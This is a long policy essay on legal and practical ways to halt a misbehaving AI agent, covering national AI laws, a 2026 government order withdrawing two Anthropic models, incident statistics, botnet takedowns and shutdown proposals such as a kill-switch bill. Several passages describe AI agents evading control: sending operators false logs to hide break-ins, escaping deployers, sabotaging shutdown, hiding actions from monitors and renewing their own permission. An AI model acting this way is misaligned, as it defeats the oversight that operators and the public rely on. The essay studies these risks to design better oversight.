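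China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the circumstances are serious. The provider can also limit or end its service to a user who breaks the law, which could cut off one agent from its model without affecting other customers. Perez leaves single-user restrictions like this one out of his count. Under a related technical document, providers should suspend users who enter unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, and an agent that runs every half hour could reach that limit in an hour.

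Newer Chinese rules, in force since July 2026, cover AI services that imitate human interaction. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Among the instruments Perez examined, this record-keeping requirement is the only binding rule on what to preserve when a service stops. It would not apply to an agent that only maintains software.

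Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws in setting out who is responsible for stopping a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Users must report the incident and help with the response. When necessary, the authorities can require a suspension or recall themselves, without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, they can act before any incident if they find a risk of serious harm, but only during a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

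Singapore has no binding AI statute. In January 2026, its media and technology regulator published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment and to make specific people accountable for the agent. An organisation that follows this advice should be able to stop its own agents more easily, but the framework gives nobody the power to stop an agent whose operator ignores the advice.

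### No American power to halt a running system

No American law on AI gives officials the power to halt a system that is already running. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The relevant section contains an explicit statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 recommends internal controls and outside auditors but contains nothing about halting AI systems. Bills that would create a federal or Californian shutdown power have not become law.

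California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report dangerous incidents, including cases in which a powerful model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what that authority should do next or gives it the power to intervene.

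California's labelling law comes closest to a power to shut down an agent. A company that licenses its AI system to others must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, and government lawyers can sue if it doesn't. The law would not stop an agent that harasses people but labels its messages correctly.

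American regulators have emergency powers in other fields. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It let the planes return to service in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each one needed. The agency had a statute defining whom it could order to stop, and a process for deciding when flights could resume. The officials who wanted to halt two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 had neither for AI, so they used export controls.

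### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Claude Fable 5, the public version, was released on 9 June. It was the same model with classifiers, programs that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model.

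On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans and the defenders for whom it had prepared Mythos 5.

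The government cited a demonstrated method for bypassing the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific finding of a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The order is unpublished and its precise legal basis is unknown, so it is hard to judge which side was right.

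Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government let access return in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. This was a sensible way to end a halt, but it was improvised. No AI law set the conditions for resuming or named an official to decide whether Anthropic had met them.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 the same month at the government's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. Officials can evidently influence a large, well-known company that has a continuing relationship with them, even without formal power to stop it, but they have much less influence over an anonymous person with a rented server.

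### Stopping one agent through its model

The directive shows that a government can make a provider withdraw a commercial model within hours. An agent that relied entirely on Fable 5 would have stopped acting on 12 June, but its program would have kept running, with its memory and keys intact. On a half-hourly schedule, it would have made about 900 failed requests before 1 July. It could then have carried on where it left off, so the order would only have paused it.

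A similar order against a single agent would work only if the provider could identify that agent. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, and separating one misbehaving agent from all the others requires a finer distinction. An order naming a customer's account would solve this problem, but someone would first have to link the agent's actions to that account. For the maintenance agent, that would mean going through the reseller, and the program could still switch to its open-weight model.

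Export controls are also an odd way to stop one agent, since they restrict access by foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American operator's agent could have kept using Fable 5 throughout.

An order to the agent's host would work better, but the export-control directive did not reach hosts.

### What a court can add

Courts have broader powers than AI regulators because they can issue injunctions ordering almost anyone to stop a wrongful act, even when nobody knows who is responsible. In *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011), a case Perez discusses, the English High Court ordered unidentified people to stop distributing intimate photographs from a woman's lost phone. Such an order may do little to deter an anonymous operator, but a host that knowingly helps someone break an English injunction risks being in contempt of court. Sending the host a copy of the order could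 therefore achieve more than trying to find the operator.

A claimant must still point to a recognised legal wrong, and annoyance may not be enough. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee's mass emails to Intel's staff, the California Supreme Court held that electronic messages are not a trespass against a computer system if they neither damage it nor impair its working. Under that rule, the maintenance agent's emails would clearly not be a trespass. A federal court in California had earlier barred a company from using a crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, on eBay's site after the crawler got around eBay's technical blocks. That precedent would be more useful against an agent that overwhelms a site with requests. A claim for harassment or defamation looks more promising against an agent that writes a few insulting messages every half hour.

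National borders also limit these orders. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, but the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal when people ask Google to delist results about them. Even if a court is willing to order a foreign host to act, it may have to rely on the host to comply voluntarily.

Courts can act quickly in an emergency, as American judges did when they approved the seizure of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Ordinary disputes take much longer. LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn's public profiles, fought for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could block hiQ. Legislators have sometimes given victims a remedy that doesn't require going to court. Since May 2026, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act has given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove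 intimate images published without consent. There is no similar rule for an agent's abusive comments.

Regulators and courts can also find it hard to tell whether somebody has obeyed an order. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The agency relied on a sworn statement that the company had deleted them. An operator could make a similar statement about an agent while keeping a copy of its instructions and memory, and a court would have little chance of finding out until the agent reappeared.

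### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also used the AI Incident Database to study what happens in practice. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he set aside 80 for developing his method and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. He found that 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, involved no stop.

Perez defines a stop strictly. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. The 80% therefore includes some cases in which people responded too late to interrupt the harm.

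Somebody or something did stop the system in 241 incidents:

| What stopped it | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off in the system | 32 |

Platforms and cloud providers account for only 14% of the stops, although they are often the only ones that can act against an agent whose operator is unknown. At least one of the 34 acted even though no law could have compelled it to. The share may also be low because the database mostly contains deepfakes, misinformation and biased decisions.

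Rather than read every report himself, Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the 1,400 incidents left after the initial 80. Each model classified all of them without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents he kept, and on whether a stop had been possible in about 60%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, since most incidents belong in the "no stop" category. After correcting for chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 on what stopped the system and only 0.32 on whether a stop was possible.

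Perez resolved the disagreements with preregistered rules and by judging some cases himself. He also reviewed 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five, so both models can make the same mistake. The main result does not seem to depend on the disputed cases, since 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout involved no stop.

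His explanation of why nobody stopped these systems is less secure. He judged that a way to stop the system existed but went unused in 340 cases, and was possible in principle but missing in the other 632. In 506 of those 632, he concluded that legal authority was missing, since the technology already existed. But one of his rules automatically counted cases of deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as lacking legal authority. Someone who thinks the main difficulty is detecting such material could classify many of these cases as technical, which would weaken the argument that new legal powers are the main need.

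For agents the pattern is reversed. Perez classified 120 incidents as involving agentic systems, meaning those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of these incidents, 81 caused physical harm. Among the agentic cases where a stop was possible but missing, he found a technical gap in 30 and a legal one in only five. The 30 were fifteen vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Six cases are far too few to show what usually prevents people from stopping software agents, and the problem may be quite different from that of a car that fails to see a lorry.

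People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no agency. Cars and robots probably explain much of this difference, so it is only mildly encouraging. A robotaxi has a known owner and needs a permit that a regulator can suspend, whereas nobody needs a permit to run an OpenClaw agent. The database also misses unreported incidents, including those in which an operator noticed a problem and switched the agent off.

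### Cutting off the electricity

If every other measure fails, a government might try to cut off an AI system's electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly if a system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow.

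One paper describes six escalating responses: detecting the problem, revoking the system's credentials or disconnecting it voluntarily, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, compelling network companies to cut the connection, and disconnecting the site from the grid. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the costliest and least precise. Each step can fail. For example, the system may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or have copies running on machines that the developer doesn't control. Cutting the network connection involves many private companies, and a single missed route may keep the system online.

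In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model and adapts it into an agent for cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre, so the model's developer has no control over it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

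Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous example because they think officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. In a case like this one, officials would have to act within the law. If the companies involved refused to help, the realistic route would be a court order, which could make the data centre's owner shut down the machines but would take time to get.

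Cutting grid power to a data centre would add little. Data centres have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the owner cooperates, it can switch off the right machines itself, and if it refuses, backup power may keep them running. A grid cut-off is most useful in the narrow case where the owner is unreachable and the backup eventually runs out.

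The paper covers only US authority over places where advanced models run, and only systems that can't quickly move elsewhere. Some agents seem able to move to almost any device, in which case shutting down the machines they run on probably won't stop them. Even when an agent can't move, those machines may be hard to find, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

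The host can stop the maintenance agent by switching off its server. If the host refused, the maintainers would need a court order, and the agent could keep posting until they got one.

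## Getting several companies to stop one agent together

A court order to the maintenance agent's host would stop it on one server, but not a copy that somebody started elsewhere with the same keys. Stopping an agent for good usually takes several companies, but Perez found no law or standard that requires firms sharing a deployment to help one another halt it. The closest is a rule in the EU's AI Act that doesn't mention stopping, but requires suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

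### Why each company waits

When one company blocks an agent, the agent can keep operating through another, and the first company has no particular reason to warn the second. Each company also holds only part of the evidence, and privacy law and commercial caution discourage them from sharing it. Reid and colleagues argue that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some gaps of this kind.

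Each company may also wait for another to act. A firm that suspends a customer risks losing that customer and facing a complaint, while most of the benefit goes to others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called a simple version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that any one of *n* companies could end a harm alone, that acting costs *c*, and that each company loses a larger amount *b* if nobody acts. If the companies can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*) to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). This chance rises with the number of companies. If *c* is a fifth of *b*, it is 4% with two companies and about 13% with five.

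Real agents are a harder case because most of the companies can stop only part of the agent. The harm also falls mainly on outsiders, so a company may have no selfish reason to act.

### The Conficker Working Group

Computer-security specialists have dealt with a similar problem in botnets. Conficker, a program that spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows from November 2008, infected millions of computers. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. Conficker's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to send the machines instructions.

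Researchers worked out how the program generated its lists, so they could register the names first. A small company called Support Intelligence began buying up to 500 names a day at its own expense. In late January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain-name system. Microsoft approached Neustar, which ran the .biz domain, at about the same time. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and on 3 February its staff met Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the main domain registries in Atlanta. They announced their partnership nine days later, and it became known as the Conficker Working Group.

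The group's work was easier because just three companies ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The group pointed the domain names it registered at its own servers, which recorded the infected machines that connected to them. It kept these records at Georgia Tech, a university that rival security firms accepted as neutral.

Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 110 national and general top-level domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade over a hundred registries to block them. Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), written for ICANN, reports that some national registries refused to act without a court order. Because the list changed daily, waiting even one day for a court could weaken the response. Most registries cooperated, and the group had blocked all the domains by the time the new version began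 contacting them on 1 April.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, credits the working group with keeping the worm's author from using most of the botnet. This is partly a self-assessment, since the study relies on interviews with fifteen members, who also reviewed the draft. But it also reports failures. Human error left a few domain names unregistered in March, and nearly a million computers received the new version of the worm. In April the worm's author updated some machines through direct connections between them, which didn't need domain names. Nobody identified the author, and millions of computers were still infected a year later.

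The group could not compel anyone, because its members were volunteers and each registry kept control of its own domain. One member said they "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Members worked nights and weekends and burned out, and they never agreed on when the effort should end. Several thought that two or three paid staff would have helped. Piscitello adds that nobody formally tracked who had done what or reimbursed the registries for their costs.

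Innocent websites were also at some risk. Conficker's list of domains for 13 March included one belonging to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed it, so the airline redirected it to the group's servers. The group, which worked without any public oversight, also wrongly closed a few legitimate sites but quickly restored them.

### A court order against Coreflood

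In April 2011 the US government used the courts against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The FBI seized five control servers and 29 domain names under criminal warrants. The Justice Department also sued thirteen unidentified people for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications, under laws that let it ask a court to stop continuing offences of these kinds.

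A federal judge in Connecticut issued a temporary order allowing a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, to run replacement servers. When an infected computer in the United States checked in, the replacement server sent back Coreflood's own stop command. Check-ins from American computers fell from almost 800,000 on the first day to under 100,000 about nine days later. This drop somewhat overstates the success, because a stopped copy of Coreflood didn't check in again until its computer restarted.

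The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep repeating it. The FBI asked owners for written consent to remove the program. The government also told owners how to opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running.

The judge's order solved two of the Conficker group's problems, since companies didn't have to decide for themselves whether they were allowed to act, and someone outside the operation had reviewed it. But Coreflood took years to reach a courtroom, and the order covered only computers in the United States.

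### How agents differ from botnets

A botnet runs on computers whose owners never agreed to it, and almost nobody objects when it stops. An agent, however, usually runs on a server that someone has paid for, and it may do useful work for people who want it to continue. The legal case for stopping an agent is also less clear, because stealing bank passwords is a crime in every relevant country, while posting sixty rude comments may not be.

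A fixed formula generated Conficker's domain names, so the next ones were predictable. But nobody can list in advance the accounts an agent might open or the hosts its operator might move it to. Coreflood also had a built-in stop command that every copy obeyed, while agents have no such shared command.

Freezing one server that runs an agent is far simpler than cleaning millions of infected home computers. But one abusive agent can't bring three hundred experts to a mailing list the way a threat to the whole internet can. If companies are going to cooperate against ordinary agents, they need arrangements that are set up beforehand and are easy enough to use for routine incidents, even outside working hours.

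### Perez's duty and emergency orders

Perez proposes that everyone who controls one of his six sites should have to maintain a working way to halt an agent there, and to use it when ordered. Before deployment, they would agree on an interruption plan that binds them all. The agency overseeing the system could order infrastructure companies to interrupt particular agent activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. These companies include firms that rent out computing power, services that host models, and gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

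Most hosts could meet the duty easily, because they can already suspend customers who don't pay. The plan would be harder, because a host with two employees can't negotiate with every email company and reseller that its customers use, and it may not know which servers run agents. Standard terms would be easier to follow. The host would pause the machine on a verified request, keep the disk, and confirm that the program has stopped. Lawmakers could require individual plans only for agents capable of serious damage.

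Governments could abuse a power to switch off agents, for example by silencing ones that publish criticism. Perez would require each order to state its reasons, identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, set the conditions for resuming, and name who may certify that the operator has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review. The unpublished directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have failed several of these requirements. The safeguards would do little in a country where officials ignore the courts, but such a government can already pressure hosts without a new law.

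Perez criticises existing laws for not specifying the order in which to halt the sites, but doesn't propose one himself. The interruption plan would presumably specify it. For most agents, the host should probably copy the logs and pause the program first, so that the agent can't react to the later steps. Platforms should then suspend the agent's keys before anyone starts a copy of it. The model provider can act last, because a paused program sends no requests. The exception is an agent that has to reach a safe state before it is paused, such as one halfway through moving records.

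Somebody also has to direct the companies. Perez expects that a single authority would need a way to contact every site, and would have to decide the order of the halts and check each one. Perez expects the job to be even harder if it is split among agencies. The contact list could also be a problem. During the Conficker response, ICANN found that some of its registry contacts were out of date or had no authority to act.

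An operator could avoid these orders by renting a server abroad. That would weaken an order to hosts, but the platforms where the agent has accounts could still refuse its keys, as they could with decentralised hosting.

Because a joint stop takes time, Perez also wants to limit the irreversible harm an agent can do in the meantime. The law could require a delay before certain actions take effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions would keep copies of essential records where agents can't reach them. He would limit the delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, since waiting can also be dangerous.

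### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* sets out a much more detailed procedure but covers far fewer companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Perez lists it as not enacted as of early October.

The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Officials could revise these definitions each year. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

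The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after deciding that one of the following had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
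- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower than this because it requires that an incident has already happened, but it is also much broader because its definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum level of harm. The definition could cover an agent that does something as minor as sending unwanted birthday greetings. The requirement that orders be proportionate would restrain the Secretary somewhat, but a clearer threshold would do more to restrain an official looking for a pretext.

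The exception for testing is also a problem because it might cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited in support of the bill. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion was part of structured testing, and the government would have to reply that the test legally ended when the agents escaped.

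A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's parameters and its telemetry (the technical records of its operation), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. No other proposal here is as thorough about records and verification. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

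The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Its customers would have no such right under the bill, although they might lose the most. TechRepublic raises the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on the model. The bill also allows the suspension of a single account, which would avoid most of that damage. It sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting, and it provides no compensation.

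### S.B. 1047 and computing clusters

California's S.B. 1047 would have covered some companies that only rent out computers. Its main shutdown duty would have applied to developers of very large models, who would have had to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and any derivatives they controlled. Operators of computing clusters, which are large groups of connected machines capable of training AI, would have had a separate duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

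Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and said smaller models could be just as dangerous.

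His objection is particularly strong for agents. The high threshold would have spared small hosts any cost but missed most agent programs, which need little computing power. A rule for hosts would have to depend on what an agent can do or on a specific complaint, not on how much computing power the customer rents.

### Permission that runs out

Each of these proposals requires someone to decide to stop an agent. Perez discusses the reverse, in which an agent stops unless someone decides to let it continue. He thinks processors whose licence someone must keep renewing would partly solve the problem of companies judging their own risks, depending on who renews the licence and on what evidence.

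A host could do something similar with ordinary software by asking each operator once a month to confirm that an agent should keep running, and stopping the agent if the operator doesn't. This would work well for orphaned deployments, because nobody would have to notice the agent, trace it or agree to stop it. The confirmation would have to require something the agent can't use, such as a physical security key. Otherwise an agent with access to the operator's email could renew its own permission.

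An operator who wants the harm to continue will renew, so renewal does little to stop them. It can also stop a useful agent if somebody is on holiday and misses the renewal. The host should send several warnings and pause the agent before deleting anything, and an agent that watches a patient's readings would need a person or another system to take over. Operators could avoid licensed processors by using older or foreign ones, though they would still need a host willing to run their agent without a check.

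If officials controlled renewals, they could suppress an agent by doing nothing, which is harder to challenge than an order. A refusal to renew should therefore require written reasons and carry the same right of appeal.

### A company that must act if nobody answers

Another approach is to decide before an agent starts who must act if its operator doesn't respond. The domain-name industry has moved in this direction since Conficker. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and the registries of generic top-level domains to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for a botnet, phishing or similar abuse. They must do so even if they haven't identified the person responsible, and without waiting for a volunteer to persuade them.

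For an agent on a rented server, the host is the natural choice. It would forward a specific complaint to the operator and set a deadline of a few hours. If the operator didn't answer, the host would pause the machine, keep the disk and tell the platforms where the agent had accounts. The host would need legal protection when it followed this procedure in good faith. An agent on a home computer has no host, so each service platform would be responsible only for its own site, and action by one would leave the agent's other accounts open.

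Small hosts would have to read complaints at night, which could be expensive for a firm with two employees. They could jointly pay for a shared office. The Conficker volunteers wanted something similar, a few paid staff. A shared office would also receive complaints about the same agent from several platforms. It would need rules on who may use that information, because some companies in the Conficker group had commercial reasons to want the data on infected machines.

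If a rule names a host, other companies can use that as an excuse to wait for the host to act. The rule should therefore leave those companies free to act themselves, and require platforms to pass on their evidence when they suspend an agent's account for abuse.

### Letting stakeholders decide

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an agent affects should decide each period whether it may continue. Each verified person receives a budget of a special currency and can spend it either to support the agent or to halt it. The agent can't contribute. The result determines how much computing power the agent is licensed to use, and the licence expires at the end of the period.

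The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. This gives many small contributions more weight than one large contribution of the same total. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters' score is (5 × √4)² = 100 and the objector's is 36, so the agent is allowed to run even though the objector contributed more than the supporters combined.

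To run, an agent needs a minimum level of support and a sufficient lead over the objectors. The lead it needs to start is at least as large as the lead it needs to continue, so that small changes of opinion don't keep switching it on and off. An outside safety limit caps its computing power and overrides the vote. Operators who follow the rules would have their liability capped, which gives them a reason to join.

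Chandra and colleagues suggest such a vote for cooperatives, DAOs and research consortia, and for some agents that a regulator might require to have one. Their proposal applies only where the community has clear boundaries and the harm is reversible, is not catastrophic, and grows with the computing power the agent uses. They also describe the unsolved problem that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it.

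A score that gives more weight to the number of people than to money protects the group from a rich objector, but it also lets many people who benefit slightly outvote a few who suffer badly. Suppose that all forty contributors to the maintenance agent spend 1 unit each to keep it, giving a score of 40² = 1,600. Five harassed maintainers who spend 4 units each score only 100, and each would have to spend 64 units to match that score. A vote could settle what the forty want from their agent, but it should not decide whether they may harass somebody else.

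### Restarts and wrongful stops

The table compares how each proposal answers the main practical questions. For the default host it describes one workable version.

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Order of halts | Records | Who may restart | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez's emergency order | Overseeing agency | Serious, imminent harm | Left to the plan | Copies beyond the agent's reach | Operator, once the person named in the order certifies | Prompt review |
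| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident | Not set | Model parameters and telemetry | Not set | Appeal by the company |
| S.B. 1047's cluster duty | Cluster operator | Not set | Not set | Customer's identity | Not set | Not set |
| Renewable permission | Whoever issues it | Depends on the issuer | Program stops first | Renewal history | Whoever can renew | Depends on the issuer |
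| Default host | Host | Complaint, then silence | Program, then keys | Copy of the disk | Operator who proves control | Complainant or shared fund |
| Stakeholder vote | Verified stakeholders | Contributions on each side | Computing budget ends | Computing power used | Stakeholders, by the larger lead | Supporters get refunds |

American copyright law offers a useful model for restarting suspended agents. When a host removes material after a copyright complaint, the customer can send a counter-notice. The host must then restore the material in ten to fourteen business days unless the complainant goes to court. A host that follows the procedure has legal protection against the customer's claims, and a complainant who knowingly lies can owe damages. Two weeks is too long to suspend a useful agent, but a similar procedure with a two-day limit might work. The host should still refuse a restart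 if the operator can't explain what has changed and the evidence of abuse is strong.

Compensating people for honest mistakes is harder. In American federal courts, a private party who wants a preliminary injunction must normally put up money to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. The government is exempt, although its orders could do far more damage. If a government agency orders several companies to stop an AI agent without good grounds, it should pay for the losses it causes, which would also discourage careless orders. A shared fund could cover smaller losses when a host acted reasonably on a mistaken complaint. Requiring a deposit from every complainant would deter false reports, but it would also deter valid ones from people such as volunteer maintainers.

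### The maintenance agent under two proposals

Suppose that the maintainers complain at nine in the evening, with a record of sixty hostile comments in two days.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** would probably apply to the commercial model's provider because of its size. Nobody has died and the damage is nowhere near $100 million, but the agent arguably has a goal that none of the forty intended, so the Secretary could call this a loss of control. The department seems unlikely to take up such a minor case, but if it did, it could order the provider to suspend the agent's pattern of use. The provider would have to identify that pattern in the reseller's traffic. The program would then switch to its open-weight model, which the bill wouldn't cover because the contributors earn nothing from it, and the comments would resume within half an hour. The provider would preserve its own records, but the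 agent's instructions would remain on the host's disk, where anyone with the login could change them.

**Under the default-host rule**, we assume that the repository requires automated accounts to register their host. The repository confirms the comments and forwards the complaint to the host at half past nine. The host writes to the account's contact and allows four hours for a response. The contact no longer reads those messages, so the host pauses the server at half past one, after the agent has posted about nine more batches of comments. The host keeps the disk and alerts the repository and the email company, which suspend the two keys. If a contributor starts a copy elsewhere, the copy can't post or send email from the old accounts.

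In the morning the contributors find their bug reports unsorted. The host asks them to name one person who can change the agent's instructions and shut it down. They have no rule for choosing anyone, so the agent stays paused until they agree on someone. If the complaint was wrong, they have lost some useful work but none of the agent's memory.

The default-host rule fails if the repository has no record of the host. It would also be slow if a fault made thousands of agents misbehave at once, because each host would need its own complaint and deadline. If those agents all depended on one commercial model, a single order under the Kill Switch Act could cut them all off together.
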